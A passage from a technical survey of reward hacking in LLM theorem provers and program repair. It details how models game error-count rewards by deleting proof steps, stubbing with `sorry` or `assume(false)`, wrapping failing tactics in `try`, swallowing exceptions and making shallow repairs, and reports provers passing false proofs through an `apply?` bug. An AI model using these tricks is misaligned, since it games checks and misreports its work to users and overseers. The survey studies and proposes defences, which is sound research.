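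Deleting content gains nothing if the full proof has only one error, as flat proofs often do. The incentive to delete is therefore greatest for proofs divided into many separate claims. The prover could also raise its score without deleting anything, by abandoning that structure. If it split the theorem into three goals and wrote `omega` three times in a flat block, Lean would stop at the first failure and the score would be 0.8.

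### Counting verified functions in AlphaVerus

A score used to search for verified programs has a similar weakness. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, asked the language model Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Rust programs that Verus could check. If none of a program's translations passed, a tree search tried to repair them, spending more attempts on those with higher scores:

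$$s = \frac{n_{\text{ver}} - \alpha\, n_{\text{err}} - \beta\, n_{\text{warn}}}{n_{\text{ver}} + n_{\text{unver}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{ver}}$ and $n_{\text{unver}}$ are the numbers of verified and unverified functions, and $n_{\text{err}}$ and $n_{\text{warn}}$ are the numbers of errors and warnings. Aggarwal and colleagues set the weights to $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.03$. The table scores a program with five functions, two of which fail with one error each, and also shows a larger error weight for comparison:

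| Program | Score, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Score, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five functions verified | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| One failing function deleted | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| One failing function repaired | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Both failing functions deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both failing functions repaired | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repairing one function scores slightly higher than deleting it, but deleting both functions earns the maximum score. A heavier penalty for errors makes this worse, because deletion then gains 0.60 instead of 0.44. The main obstacle is that other functions may call the deleted ones, which would cause new errors.

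The results give little reason to follow this score closely. On 85 functions from a verified version of the HumanEval benchmark, a search that always expanded the highest-scoring program solved 28.2 per cent. Two methods that ignored the score each solved 29.4 per cent. The main method, which favoured high scores but also sampled other programs, solved 32.9 per cent. The best and worst methods differed by only four functions, so the order could easily be due to chance.

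The clearest cheating in AlphaVerus was stubbing with `assume`, which makes the Verus verifier accept a statement without proof. Anything follows from a false statement, so a program containing `assume(false)` passes verification regardless of its specification. Other translations passed because their specifications were too weak. If a specification for an array function leaves out the array's length, a program can satisfy it by returning an empty array.

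Aggarwal and colleagues used three filters against such programs:

- **Text rules** reject `assume(false)`, trivial preconditions and an attribute that exempts code from verification.
- **A comparison model** checks several times whether the translation matches the original program's specification and algorithm, and rejects it if enough of the answers are negative.
- **An exploit model** tries up to 32 times to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program. If one passes, the specification is flawed and the translation is discarded.

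To measure the filters' effect, the researchers ran the system without them on 100 programs. At first, only one translation used `assume(false)`. But translations counted as successful become examples in the next round's prompts, and the model soon used `assume(false)` everywhere. The number of apparent successes kept rising while the number of correct translations levelled off. After the researchers closed that loophole, the model started using trivial specifications and a rarer debugging option that permits infinite loops.

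This was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, since the model's weights never changed. The experiment removed all the filters at once, so it does not show how much each one contributes. With the filters in place, the system translated 247 of 562 programs and collected 579 examples, each pairing a flawed specification with a trivial program that satisfied it. The figure of 247 relies on the same filters to determine which translations were faithful.

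### Repairs that only delete

Deletion was a problem in automatic program repair well before language models. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined three systems that edit a faulty program until it passes its tests. They counted an edit as a deletion if it had the same effect as removing one line or block, or inserting a statement that returns or exits early.

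| System | Patches that passed the tests | Equivalent to one deletion | Defects correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correctly fixed 3 of them. GenProg found patches that passed the tests for 18 defects, RSRepair for 10 and AE for 27. Some of the earlier systems' deletions had removed useful features or introduced security holes. GenProg found no patches when the researchers reran it with added tests that exposed its incorrect ones.

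GenProg ranked programs by the number of tests they passed, but for most of these defects the original program failed only one test, so there was hardly any partial credit to gain. The deletions succeeded because the final tests did not cover the deleted functionality.

Lean's final check catches the deletion of text that a proof needs, but an error count used to rank failed proofs does not check whether deleted text was needed. Test suites that miss the deletion of needed code have the same weakness.

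### What trained provers have done

Few provers have been trained on error counts, and apparently no one has published a measurement of whether any of them learned to delete its own proof steps. The closest observation is of the C++ repair model in *CCrepairBench*, which learned to delete faulty code when its reward depended only on whether the code compiled.

However, trained Lean provers have removed or replaced the theorem itself. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports nine kinds of cheating by a prover that had learned to exploit its reward. In one, the prover replaces a theorem's statement with the trivial `True ↔ True` but keeps its name. In another, it puts the command `#exit` above the theorem, so Lean never reads the rest of the file. Most of the others add something, such as a false axiom or a new definition that makes the problem trivial. The paper does not report how common each kind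 was.

All nine are ways to get code accepted, which that prover's reward required, so making a failed proof look better would not have earned it any reward. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* also reports accepted proofs with a hidden dependence on `sorry`, but these came from a tactic that failed silently.

Incomplete proofs are common even without an incentive to write them. *MathAdv* (2026) describes failed attempts that prove a weaker statement, skip a required case or treat a difficult step as finished, which leaves an open claim at the end of the Lean proof. A graded reward that favoured short, unfinished proofs would reinforce many of these ordinary mistakes.

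Error counts also influence training indirectly. When whole-proof generation fails on a problem, the LongCat team's data pipeline picks the attempt with the fewest errors and asks the model to repair it using Lean's feedback. Under the first example's scoring, this could favour an empty proof over a nearly complete one with three errors. A poor choice mostly just wastes a repair attempt, because the pipeline saves the series of attempts only if it ends in a valid proof of the right theorem.

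### Useful placeholders

Several systems use `sorry` to keep a sound outline while they work on the missing parts, so a blanket ban would remove a useful tool.

The LongCat model's sketches prove the main theorem in full from helper lemmas that each end in `sorry`. One Putnam problem asks for a proof that if $n+1$ is divisible by 24, then so is the sum of the divisors of $n$. The sketch states four such lemmas about remainders and sums of divisors, and the main proof combines them. The verification tool marks each proof as failed, passed, or correct apart from `sorry`. A sketch needs the last result, while a finished proof has to pass.

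Other systems insert the placeholders after a failure. *APOLLO* (2025) finds each failing part of a proof, tries to fix it or replaces it with `sorry`, and repeats this until Lean reports no errors. The agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) can leave gaps in an attempt, and the checking code returns the goal at each gap so that the agent can fill it later. Final proofs cannot contain `sorry`, and a separate language model checks that the theorem has not changed.

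Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sorry to QED*, point out that replacing a whole proof with `sorry` removes every error but also discards the model's decomposition of the proof. Their system, MathEye, therefore replaces the smallest block around an error first and tries the next larger one if the error remains. Lean accepts the resulting outline apart from its gaps, and a mathematician then confirms selected claims in ordinary notation. With the mathematician's help, MathEye solved 28 of 30 problems, while five automated systems together solved 9.

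In all these systems, the placeholder marks work still to be done. A reward for writing one changes its purpose.

### Deliberate credit for unfinished proofs

Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-Prover-V2 Reward Functions*, undated documentation for a set of ready-made rewards, describes a reward that deliberately gives partial credit to proofs that contain `sorry`. An incomplete proof scores between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on how many tactics it uses. A complete proof scores 0.5, plus up to 0.4 for the complexity of its tactics, and one that matches an expected answer scores 1.

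In the documented example, an induction proof handles the base case, leaves the inductive step as `sorry`, and scores 0.25. The theorem concerns the sum of the first $n$ natural numbers, but its formal statement is false, so no correct proof could replace the `sorry`. In Lean's library, `range n` contains the numbers from 0 to $n-1$, so for $n = 1$ the sum is 0, while the stated formula gives 1. A second example fills in the inductive step for the same false statement and scores 0.85.

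These scores are possible because the documented test for completeness checks only whether the text contains `sorry` or `admitted`, not whether Lean accepts the proof. The tactic bonus also rewards padding in both incomplete and complete proofs.

A second reward function adds up to 0.3 for a proof's use of subgoals and up to 0.2 for their depth. If these bonuses also apply to incomplete proofs, an elaborate outline full of `sorry` could earn 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for a short finished proof. Fireworks AI publishes no training results for these functions, so their effect on a prover is unknown.

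### Defences and their costs

The next table applies four rules to versions of the three-claim proof. In the second column, each `sorry` counts as one error. The third column uses the same count in the per-step score, with 0 for a script with no tactics. The last column ignores errors and gives the share of the three original claims the prover has proved.

| Version | Errors only | `sorry` counted | Divided by tactics | Fixed claims |
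|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims fail | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0 |
| First claim proved with `nlinarith` | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Three claims ending in `sorry` | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Whole proof is `sorry` | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty proof | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten copies of `have : 1 = 1 := rfl` | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 |

Only the last rule gives the highest score to the version that made real progress.

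Counting each `sorry` as an error stops the prover from gaining by replacing a failed tactic with a stub. The prover can still lower the count by deleting content, and using one `sorry` for the whole theorem scores better than using three for its parts. The training code also has to count each `sorry` from the script's syntax, because Lean's warning does not include the number.

A stricter rule ranks any proof with a placeholder below every proof with an error. A proof with two finished claims and one admitted gap then scores lower than an empty proof. The rule also trains the prover to fill gaps with tactics that are bound to fail, which makes the attempt less informative for a later repair. Applying the rule only to finished proofs and scoring sketches as a separate task avoids both problems.

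The training code can supply the theorem and compare the submitted version with the original. The LongCat team compares syntax trees and rejects proofs that change the statement or the definitions around it. This check takes relatively little compute, but it protects only the statement, so the prover can still delete its own intermediate claims.

The last column of the table covers the case where those claims are also fixed in advance. Deletion no longer helps, because a missing claim counts the same as a failed one. But a person or another model has to write the outline, and the prover cannot switch to a better argument. If one of the supplied claims is false, even a perfect prover cannot earn full marks. Equal credit for each claim still encourages the prover to finish the easy ones and leave the hard one.

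AlphaVerus's score would still reward deletion even if the denominator stayed at the original five functions. With an error weight of 0.5, deleting the two failing functions would remove their errors and raise the score from 0.4 to 0.6. Counting each missing function as an error would keep the score at 0.4. The original Dafny program could supply the list of required functions, though a good translation may divide the code differently.

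A Lean theorem comes with no such list, so a system has to judge the prover's own decomposition. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) keeps a decomposition for training only if the proposed lemmas provably imply the original theorem and earn a positive score for reducing its structure. It also tests lemmas on random inputs, which can expose false ones. A prover therefore gains nothing by restating the theorem as a single unproved lemma. The drawback is that the most useful lemma is sometimes more complicated than the theorem. Proofs by induction, for example, often need a stronger statement than the original.

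Another approach is to penalise harder gaps more. MathEye does this because minimising only the number of open claims would always favour one gap covering the entire theorem. Chen and colleagues ask a language model to rate each claim's difficulty from 0 to 1, where 1 is the difficulty of the full theorem. They add a measure of the claim's size to this rating, average the sums over the selected claims, and add a penalty for the share of all the proof's claims and assumptions that they select.

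This is reasonable for choosing which questions to ask a mathematician, but it would be easy to exploit as a training reward. A prover could lower the average by adding easy gaps, or shrink the final penalty by adding irrelevant claims that Lean can check. It could also learn which hard claims the language model underrates.

Dividing by length to get a per-step score also rewards padding here. Ten copies of the same trivial step earn 0.9, more than the version with a proved claim. AlphaVerus's score has the same weakness at the level of functions. With an error weight of 0.5, adding five trivial verified functions to the earlier example would raise its score from 0.4 to 0.7.

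Removing unused steps before scoring would catch much of this padding, but it is hard to tell which steps in an unfinished proof are useless. In one case described by Chen and colleagues, a model stated a helpful fact and then ended the proof with `sorry`, so nothing in the script referred to the fact. A filter that only checked for references would have removed the fact as padding, although the proof needed it, so they wrote rules to infer such missing connections from the mathematical statements.

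## Tactics that fail quietly

A prover can keep a failing step instead of deleting it, and stop Lean from reporting the failure. Several Lean tactics run another tactic and continue if it fails. These are harmless in a finished proof, which still has to pass Lean's checks, but in a failed proof they can remove most of the errors that a graded reward counts. A related kind of quiet failure has also produced false proofs that passed.

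### How Lean catches a failure

When a tactic such as `omega` fails, it throws an exception, which becomes an error message only if nothing catches it. The simplest way to catch it is `try omega`. According to Lean's reference manual, `try` succeeds whether or not the tactic inside it does. The table shows what happens in five common forms when the inner tactic `t` fails.

| Form | Exception | Goal | Error message |
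|---|---|---|---|
| `try t` | Lean catches it | Stays as it was | None |
| `first`, with `t` and then the do-nothing tactic `skip` | Lean catches it and runs `skip` | Stays as it was | None |
| `repeat t` | Lean catches it and stops repeating | Keeps the changes from earlier, successful rounds | None |
| `any_goals t` | Lean catches it, unless `t` fails on every goal | Stays open wherever `t` fails | Only if `t` fails on every goal |
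| `all_goals try t` | Lean catches it on every goal | Stays open wherever `t` fails | None |

The manual warns that `repeat` runs forever if its tactic never fails, so every `repeat` that finishes has caught a failure.

The manual also notes that Lean's tactic language cannot distinguish between reasons for failure. Lean can switch off its usual recovery from unknown names inside a `try`, so the `try` treats a misspelt lemma name like a failed calculation.

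The combinator `<;>` does not catch errors, but it prevents the error caused by running a tactic when no goals remain. In `t <;> s`, Lean runs `s` on every goal that `t` leaves, so if `t` leaves none, `s` never runs. If `s` were on its own line after `t`, it would cause an error.

### Five errors become one

This theorem has five true claims, none of which `omega` can prove:

```lean
theorem five (x : Nat) (h : 2 < x) :
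    4 < x * x ∧ 2 * x < x * x ∧ 8 < x * x * x ∧
    4 * x < x * x * x ∧ 2 * (x * x) < x * x * x := by
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · omega
  · omega
  · omega
  · omega
  · omega
```

The first tactic splits the theorem into five goals. Each bullet fails separately, so Lean reports five errors. If the prover replaces each bullet with the line `try omega`, Lean runs `omega` on the first goal five times, catches every failure, and reports a single "unsolved goals" error at the end. The table compares these two versions with two others, using the scores from earlier sections. The last column averages Kim and Yun's scores, which are −0.05 for a tactic before the first error and −0.10 for any later one.

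| Lines after the statement | Errors | Count score | Per-step score | Ladder | Mean tactic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refine`, then five of `· omega` | 5 failed tactics | 0 | 0.17 | 0.3 | −0.09 |
| `refine`, then five of `· try omega` | 5 "unsolved goals" | 0 | 0.17 | 0.4 | −0.09 |
| `refine`, then five of `try omega` | 1 "unsolved goals" | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| `refine` only | 1 "unsolved goals" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.05 |

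None of the four versions proves any of the claims. The `try` lowers the error count only if it replaces the bullet, because a bullet reports an error if its goal is still open at the end. A `have` statement with its own `by` block also reports an error in that case.

The mean tactic score in the last two rows is correct only if the training code doesn't assign the final error to any tactic and so counts every wrapped step as error-free. Lean places an "unsolved goals" message at the word `by`, before the first tactic. Training code that only compares positions would therefore give every tactic −0.10, and wrapping would lower the mean score.

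Deleting the five failing lines gives the same count score as wrapping them, but reduces the per-step score to 0. Dividing by length doesn't protect against wrapping, because wrapping keeps the lines.

Wrapping tactics in `try` is also a safer way to raise the score than submitting a stub, because `try omega` still closes the goal whenever `omega` can. If the script succeeds with probability $p$, wrapping leaves $p$ unchanged and raises the count score of a failure from 0 to 0.8. The average gain is $0.8(1-p)$, which is positive for any $p$ below 1. Under a binary reward, wrapping gains nothing.

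### Ordinary use in finished proofs

Wrappers such as `try` are useful when one line has to deal with several cases. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) includes a proof of an olympiad identity about cosines. The proof needs $\sin(2\pi/7)$ to be positive, so it applies a lemma that leaves two inequalities to prove, $0 < 2\pi/7$ and $2\pi/7 < \pi$. A chain of three `try` steps then runs on both. It doesn't matter which step proves which inequality, and the surrounding `have` would raise an error if either remained unproved.

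Such chains are especially useful to a whole-proof prover, which cannot see the goals that Lean will produce, because each added alternative raises the chance that one of them works. Training on a binary reward could therefore make wrappers more common without any gaming, so a rise in their rate would not be evidence of gaming. A rise in wrapped steps that change nothing would be a better warning sign, especially if it appeared mainly in failed proofs.

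Trained provers also write useless chains of tactics. *RePro* (2026) prints a failed proof by the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 for a theorem that simplifies a polynomial over the real numbers. The proof calls `norm_num`, a tactic for numerical simplification, and then repeats `<;> omega` for over 100 lines, although `omega` does not work on real numbers. The whole chain fails if any part of it fails, so Lean reports one error however long the chain is. A per-step score that counted each `omega` would therefore be about 0.99.

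These are individual examples, so they show neither how often provers write such steps nor whether training increases the rate.

### When a quiet failure passes as a proof

The wrappers described so far can only raise the score of a failed proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also produced incomplete proofs that its checking pipeline accepted.

The `apply?` tactic searches Lean's library for a lemma that fits the current goal. People use it while writing a proof and then replace it with the lemma it finds. *LeanTree* (2025) warns that leaving it in a finished proof has the same effect as `sorry`. Lean normally prints a warning, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions before 4.20.0 that could suppress it. Lean then reported success for a theorem its kernel had not properly checked.

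Ren and colleagues trained and tested their models with Lean 4.9.0. Their largest model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 PutnamBench problems. The 7-billion-parameter model appeared to solve 13 others. They presented this as "skill discovery" and noted that the smaller model often used lemmas about cardinal numbers. Jiang (2025) opened a discussion of the results, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on the Lean community's forum. Within a day, a participant pointed out that both of the smaller model's proofs printed in the paper used `apply?` and otherwise proved almost nothing.

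Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three affected proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F. A search of the released miniF2F solutions found no others that used `apply?`. The affected miniF2F proof was in the validation half of the benchmark, so it did not change the published test score.

Both *LeanTree* and Ammanamanchi et al. treat the case as a model learning to exploit a loophole through reinforcement learning. This is plausible, because a false proof that passed earned the full reward. But the 13 extra solutions came from the mode in which the model writes a proof without reasoning first. Ren et al. built that mode by expert iteration, which adds accepted proofs to the training data for the next round, so false proofs could also have spread that way. Comparing how often `apply?` appeared before and after reinforcement learning would help separate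 the two explanations.

The most systematic check came in August 2026, in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. Its authors ran the 7B model on 659 PutnamBench problems with Lean 4.15.0, where the problem persisted. They used both plain sampling and a tree search, and then removed every accepted proof that depended on an unproved placeholder:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Removed | Remaining |
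|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of attempts with plain sampling appeared to solve five more problems, but the number of valid solutions rose only from 9 to 10. Tree search found more valid proofs and more false ones. Its reward includes the share of attempts that Lean accepts, so a false success can steer the search towards similar attempts. However, at 128 attempts the false share was almost the same, 44 per cent for sampling and 43 per cent for search. The paper does not attribute the false proofs to the search. Each figure comes from a single run.

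To find the false proofs, the researchers added the command `#print axioms` to every accepted proof and checked it again. The command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on, including `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. The server that gave the original verdicts had already checked for `sorry` but missed these cases. The researchers applied the same test to two other provers and three other benchmarks and found no more accepted proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, so the problem was specific to one prover on one benchmark.

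One of the false proofs also surrounds such a step with ordinary code. It appears to prove a 1997 Putnam problem by induction, with a base case, an inductive step and several lines that pass the result along. The inductive step ends in a series of `try` blocks, the last of which contains `apply?`. Without that block, the proof no longer compiles.

Listing the axioms is not a complete safeguard. Rute explains that in Lean 4.9.0 the bug kept the theorem out of Lean's environment, so the command would have returned an error saying that the theorem did not exist. Training code that only searched the output for `sorryAx` would have missed this, and so would a separate tool that rechecks finished proofs, because the tool would have had no theorem to check. In Jiang's discussion, another participant found that a pre-release version of Lean 4.19 listed no axioms for a false theorem proved with `sorry`.

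It is safer to confirm that the exact theorem exists and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions of Lean and including the strictest available checks in the training reward. Updating Lean does not remove every risk. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof passing in version 4.33.1.

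Some systems block the placeholder earlier. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` unless the user enables it, which is simple but covers only that tactic. According to a participant in Jiang's discussion, Pantograph, another interface to Lean, rejects during proof search any tactic that inserts a placeholder.

### Swallowed exceptions in ordinary programs

A Python program can hide a crash in much the same way:

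```python
try:
    answer = solve(data)
except Exception:
    answer = 0
print(answer)
```

If `solve` crashes, the program prints 0 and finishes normally. This raises the reward from −0.6 to −0.3 on CodeRL's error ladder, and from 0.2 to 0.6 on SecureCodeRL's. It also avoids RLTF's penalty on the line that crashed, and the program passes any test whose correct answer is 0.

As with `try` in Lean, catching exceptions from `solve` changes nothing when `solve` works, so it raises the expected reward whenever a crash is possible. It is less clear whether models learn to do this. RLTF training led to fewer crashes but more wrong answers in a larger model. Swallowed exceptions could explain that result, but so could real fixes that left other mistakes in place.

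An accepted Lean proof is equally valid with or without a `try`, but a program that passes its tests may still return 0 on an input the tests did not cover, and its user would not know that anything had failed.

### Detecting steps that do nothing

The most direct defence is to compare the goals before and after each step. In the theorem with five claims, every `try omega` leaves all five goals unchanged, so training code can count it as a failed step. Lean already records these goals for its editor, so the proof doesn't have to run twice. The comparison also catches tactics that do nothing and raise no error even without a wrapper such as `try`. Participants in Jiang's discussion reported that `ring_nf`, which rewrites algebraic expressions, could make no progress and still not throw an exception.

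Padding such as `have : 1 = 1 := rfl` and a misguided `exfalso` both change the goal without making progress, so they would pass the comparison. The check can also penalise useful chains of tactics. In the proof about $\sin(2\pi/7)$, one of the `try` steps might close one inequality and do nothing for the other, so the code has to compare the combined effect on all the goals.

Lean's mathematical library includes a linter, an automatic style checker, that warns about tactics with no effect. It makes a similar comparison. But linters of this kind are for tidying finished proofs and usually skip a theorem that already has errors. A failed proof that ends in "unsolved goals" would therefore get no warnings, so training code would need its own version of the check.

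Another option is to remove the wrappers and run the proof again. Without `try`, the first `omega` fails and ends the block, so the ladder score returns to 0.3 and the first error returns to the right step. But Lean still reports only one error, so the count score stays at 0.8 unless the training code also restores the bullets. Removing wrappers can also break a correct proof that needs them for several cases, so the second run should affect only the scores of failed proofs. With `first`, there may be several alternatives and no obvious one to keep.

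A gentler version would keep the parts that worked and remove the rest. Lean's `try?` tactic does something similar. According to Lean's documentation, it can run a script built from `first`, `<;>` and `try`, then return suggestions. This could tidy a successful proof, but it would not show how to score the steps that failed.

For a count score, it may be simpler to count each open goal listed in an "unsolved goals" message instead of counting the message once. The version with five `try omega` lines then has a count of five, the same as the version with bullets, so wrapping tactics in `try` doesn't improve the score. But a prover that never splits the theorem leaves only one goal open and scores 0.8, so this rule discourages splitting.

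## Repairs that silence an error without advancing the proof

A prover can also remove an error by rewriting the faulty step in ordinary Lean code, rather than deleting it or wrapping it in `try`. Some of these edits correct the mistake, but others are shallow repairs, which remove or move the error without bringing the proof closer to completion.

### One failed proof and four edits

```lean
theorem cube (x : Nat) (h : 3 ≤ x) :
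    20 < x * x * x ∧ 8 < x * x := by
  have h1 : 10 ≤ x * x := by omega
  have h2 : 30 ≤ x * x * x := by omega
  have h3 : 3 * 3 ≤ x * x := Nat.mul_le_mull h h
  exact ⟨by omega, by omega⟩
```

The theorem is true, but the first two claims in its proof are false when `x` is 3, because the square is then 9 and the cube is 27. The third claim is true, and the only error in its proof is a misspelling of the lemma `Nat.mul_le_mul`. The last line causes no error because Lean lets it use all three claims as if they were proved.

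| Edit | What Lean reports | Errors | Remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two `omega` failures, one unknown name | 3 | – |
| Correct the lemma name | Two `omega` failures | 2 | Easier |
| Change `h1` to the trivial `0 ≤ x * x` | One `omega` failure, one unknown name | 2 | Harder |
| Try `nlinarith` on `h1` | One `linarith` failure, one `omega` failure, one unknown name | 3 | Unchanged |
| Postpone the proof of `h1` | Two `omega` failures, one unknown name | 3 | Unchanged |

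Correcting the name is a real repair because it proves `h3`, which gives the second half of the theorem and, after one multiplication, the first half.

The trivial claim lowers the error count by the same amount. But in the original script, `h2` followed from `h1` and `h` by one multiplication, and after the edit nothing implies `h2`. The same edit would be a real repair if no later step needed `h1`.

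Replacing `omega` with `nlinarith` changes only the wording of the error message, since no tactic can prove a false claim. The last edit uses `suffices`, which lets a script use a claim before proving it. This moves the failed proof of `h1` to the last line, so the first error comes one claim later. A score based on the position of the first error could rise as a result.

### Measuring progress

Three measures could distinguish these edits better than the error count does: the number of goals closed, the change in the remaining goals, and the share of new attempts that complete the proof. For the last measure, a fixed prover tries several times to finish the proof, starting from only the steps that Lean accepted.

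| Edit | Claims proved | Original claims proved | Change in goals | Fresh continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the name | 1 | 1 | One goal fewer | More should succeed |
| Trivial claim | 1 | 0 | One goal fewer, another with a weaker assumption | Little change |
| Different tactic | 0 | 0 | None | No change |
| Postponed proof | 0 | 0 | None | No change |

Counting proved claims gives a trivial claim full credit unless the list of claims stays fixed. It stays fixed in one example from *APOLLO*, where the system replaces the failing proofs of six lemmas with `sorry`, closes four of the lemmas automatically and sends the other two back to the language model. The number of lemmas closed is a fair measure of progress there because their statements have not changed.

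Comparing goals identifies the two edits that change nothing. It also identifies the trivial claim, because `h2` has the same goal as before with a weaker assumption and so cannot be easier to prove. Most comparisons are less clear, because Lean has no general test for which of two different goals is easier.

Fresh continuations come closest to measuring progress directly. The prover starts with the useful fact that `x * x` is at least 9 after the name correction, but with a fact that does not help after the trivial edit. The failed claims must be removed, however, because no continuation could succeed after any of the four edits if the prover had to keep `h2`.

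This measure takes a lot of compute and is noisy. Suppose a repair raises the share of successful continuations from 5 to 10 per cent. With 32 continuations before the repair and 32 after it, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 points, which is larger than the improvement. The measure also depends on the prover. A strong prover would finish this short theorem from any version of the script, while on a very hard theorem the share may be zero for every version.

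Checking for false claims also helps. *BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026) planted false lemmas in proof plans, confirmed in Lean that they were false, and rejected any repaired plan that still contained one. In the example, the single value `x = 3` refutes both `h1` and `h2`.

### When the count moves the wrong way

A genuine repair can raise the error count, as adding a missing bracket did in an earlier example. So can correcting a false claim. Suppose a script's only error is a failed proof of `10 ≤ x * x`, and two later steps pass because they use that claim. If the prover changes the 10 to 9 and proves the corrected claim, both later steps may fail. If they do, the count rises from one to two, although the script no longer depends on a false statement.

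One small correction can also remove several errors from the count. The repair prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) directs the model to prioritize early syntax or scope errors because they could cause later ones. This is good advice for repair, but a reward for each removed message would credit the same edit several times.

### Training a model on broken proofs

*Baldur* (2023), an early system, used language models to write whole proofs in Isabelle and repair them from the checker's error messages. Training a model to repair proofs requires pairs of failed and corrected proofs, which are scarce because people usually publish only the finished version.

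Wang and colleagues made such pairs by damaging correct Lean proofs. Their dataset, APRIL, contains 260,125 broken proofs made in four ways:

- **Lemma swaps** replace one lemma with a related one that a search engine finds.
- **Tactic swaps** replace one to three tactics with similar ones, such as `linarith` for `nlinarith`.
- **Line errors** come from hiding one line and asking a language model to fill it in.
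- **Multi-line errors** come from hiding up to half of the proof, from some line to the end, and asking the model to finish it.

Wang and colleagues kept only the versions that Lean rejected. During training, the model receives the broken proof, the faulty line, the goal at that point and Lean's message. It learns to write a short explanation, a suggested fix and the original correct proof.

The test set contains 1,835 broken proofs of theorems that were not used in training, with one repair attempt each. The table gives the results for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B:

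| Error type | Share of dataset (%) | Repaired before training (%) | Repaired after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma swap | 59.5 | 12.7 | 36.8 |
| Tactic swap | 23.9 | 19.6 | 41.7 |
| Line | 7.0 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| Multi-line | 9.5 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| All | 100 | 15.5 | 34.6 |

The model became much better at undoing swaps, but its performance hardly changed on errors written by a language model, which are presumably closer to a prover's own mistakes. This may be because these errors make up only a sixth of the data. Versions trained on a single type of error, without explanations, repaired 25.5 per cent of the line errors and 24.3 per cent of the multi-line errors. These are modest gains on test sets of 200 and 144 proofs.

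The results were different for Qwen3-4B, a general model. Training raised its overall repair rate from 1.1 to 27.4 per cent and its repair rate on line errors from 2.5 to 16.0 per cent. It therefore learned more than how to reverse swaps, though some of the gain may come from learning to write Lean.

The stated test for success is that the repaired proof compiles. On its own, this would also accept `sorry` or a changed theorem.

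### Planted errors and wrong plans

Every broken proof in APRIL is close to a correct one, so the training target is always a nearby proof. A prover's own failed attempt may follow a plan that cannot work, and the prover may then need to abandon most of the script. Training on APRIL could teach a model to keep patching such a script.

Wang and colleagues also tried to collect natural failures. They gave failed proofs from a small prover to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which typically rewrote the whole proof instead of repairing it. They left these attempts out of the dataset because they were new proofs rather than corrections. However, a new proof may be necessary when the failed one followed a wrong plan.

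Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, used a 4-billion-parameter APRIL model to repair errors from a real proof search. Whenever Lean rejected a tactic, the model received the goal, the tactic and the error message, and suggested a replacement. In the run with eight candidate tactics per goal and one repair attempt each, Lean rejected 89,634 tactics, and the model turned 5,543 of them (6.2 per cent) into steps that Lean accepted. With repair, the search solved 83 theorems that it had not solved without it, but failed on 6 that it had previously solved.

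There were therefore about 67 accepted repairs for every newly solved theorem. The other 66 were not necessarily shallow, since some helped with theorems that the search would have solved anyway, and most accepted steps in a tree search don't become part of a finished proof even without repair. But a scheme that rewards each removed error would have rewarded all 5,543 repairs.

The model fixed 14.6 per cent of the "no progress" errors but only 1.8 per cent of the type mismatches. Almost any tactic that changes the goal removes a "no progress" error, so the higher rate may include many shallow repairs. The low rate for type mismatches is consistent with the concern about local patching, because APRIL consists mostly of lemma swaps, which often cause type mismatches. However, the model had learned to repair whole proofs rather than single tactics, and many rejected tactics may have had no useful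 replacement.

Khrulev compares local faults with missing proofs more directly, using small blueprints, which are proof plans that list formal statements and the dependencies between them. Of 91 plans with a local fault, such as a false lemma or a missing assumption, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired 79 by making one structured edit at a time. In another 39 plans, the statements were correct but at least one lacked a proof, and the model completed only 16. The gap was similar when the model rewrote the whole file, with 81 and 13 successes, so the restriction to small edits does not explain the difference.

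Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, found a smaller gap in Isabelle. They tested GPT-5.6 on six failures from the history of real projects and six artificial ones, made by removing a proof from a working file. Each run allowed up to four attempts. Under each of three set-ups, the model succeeded in all 18 runs on the artificial failures and in 11 to 14 of 18 runs on the historical ones.

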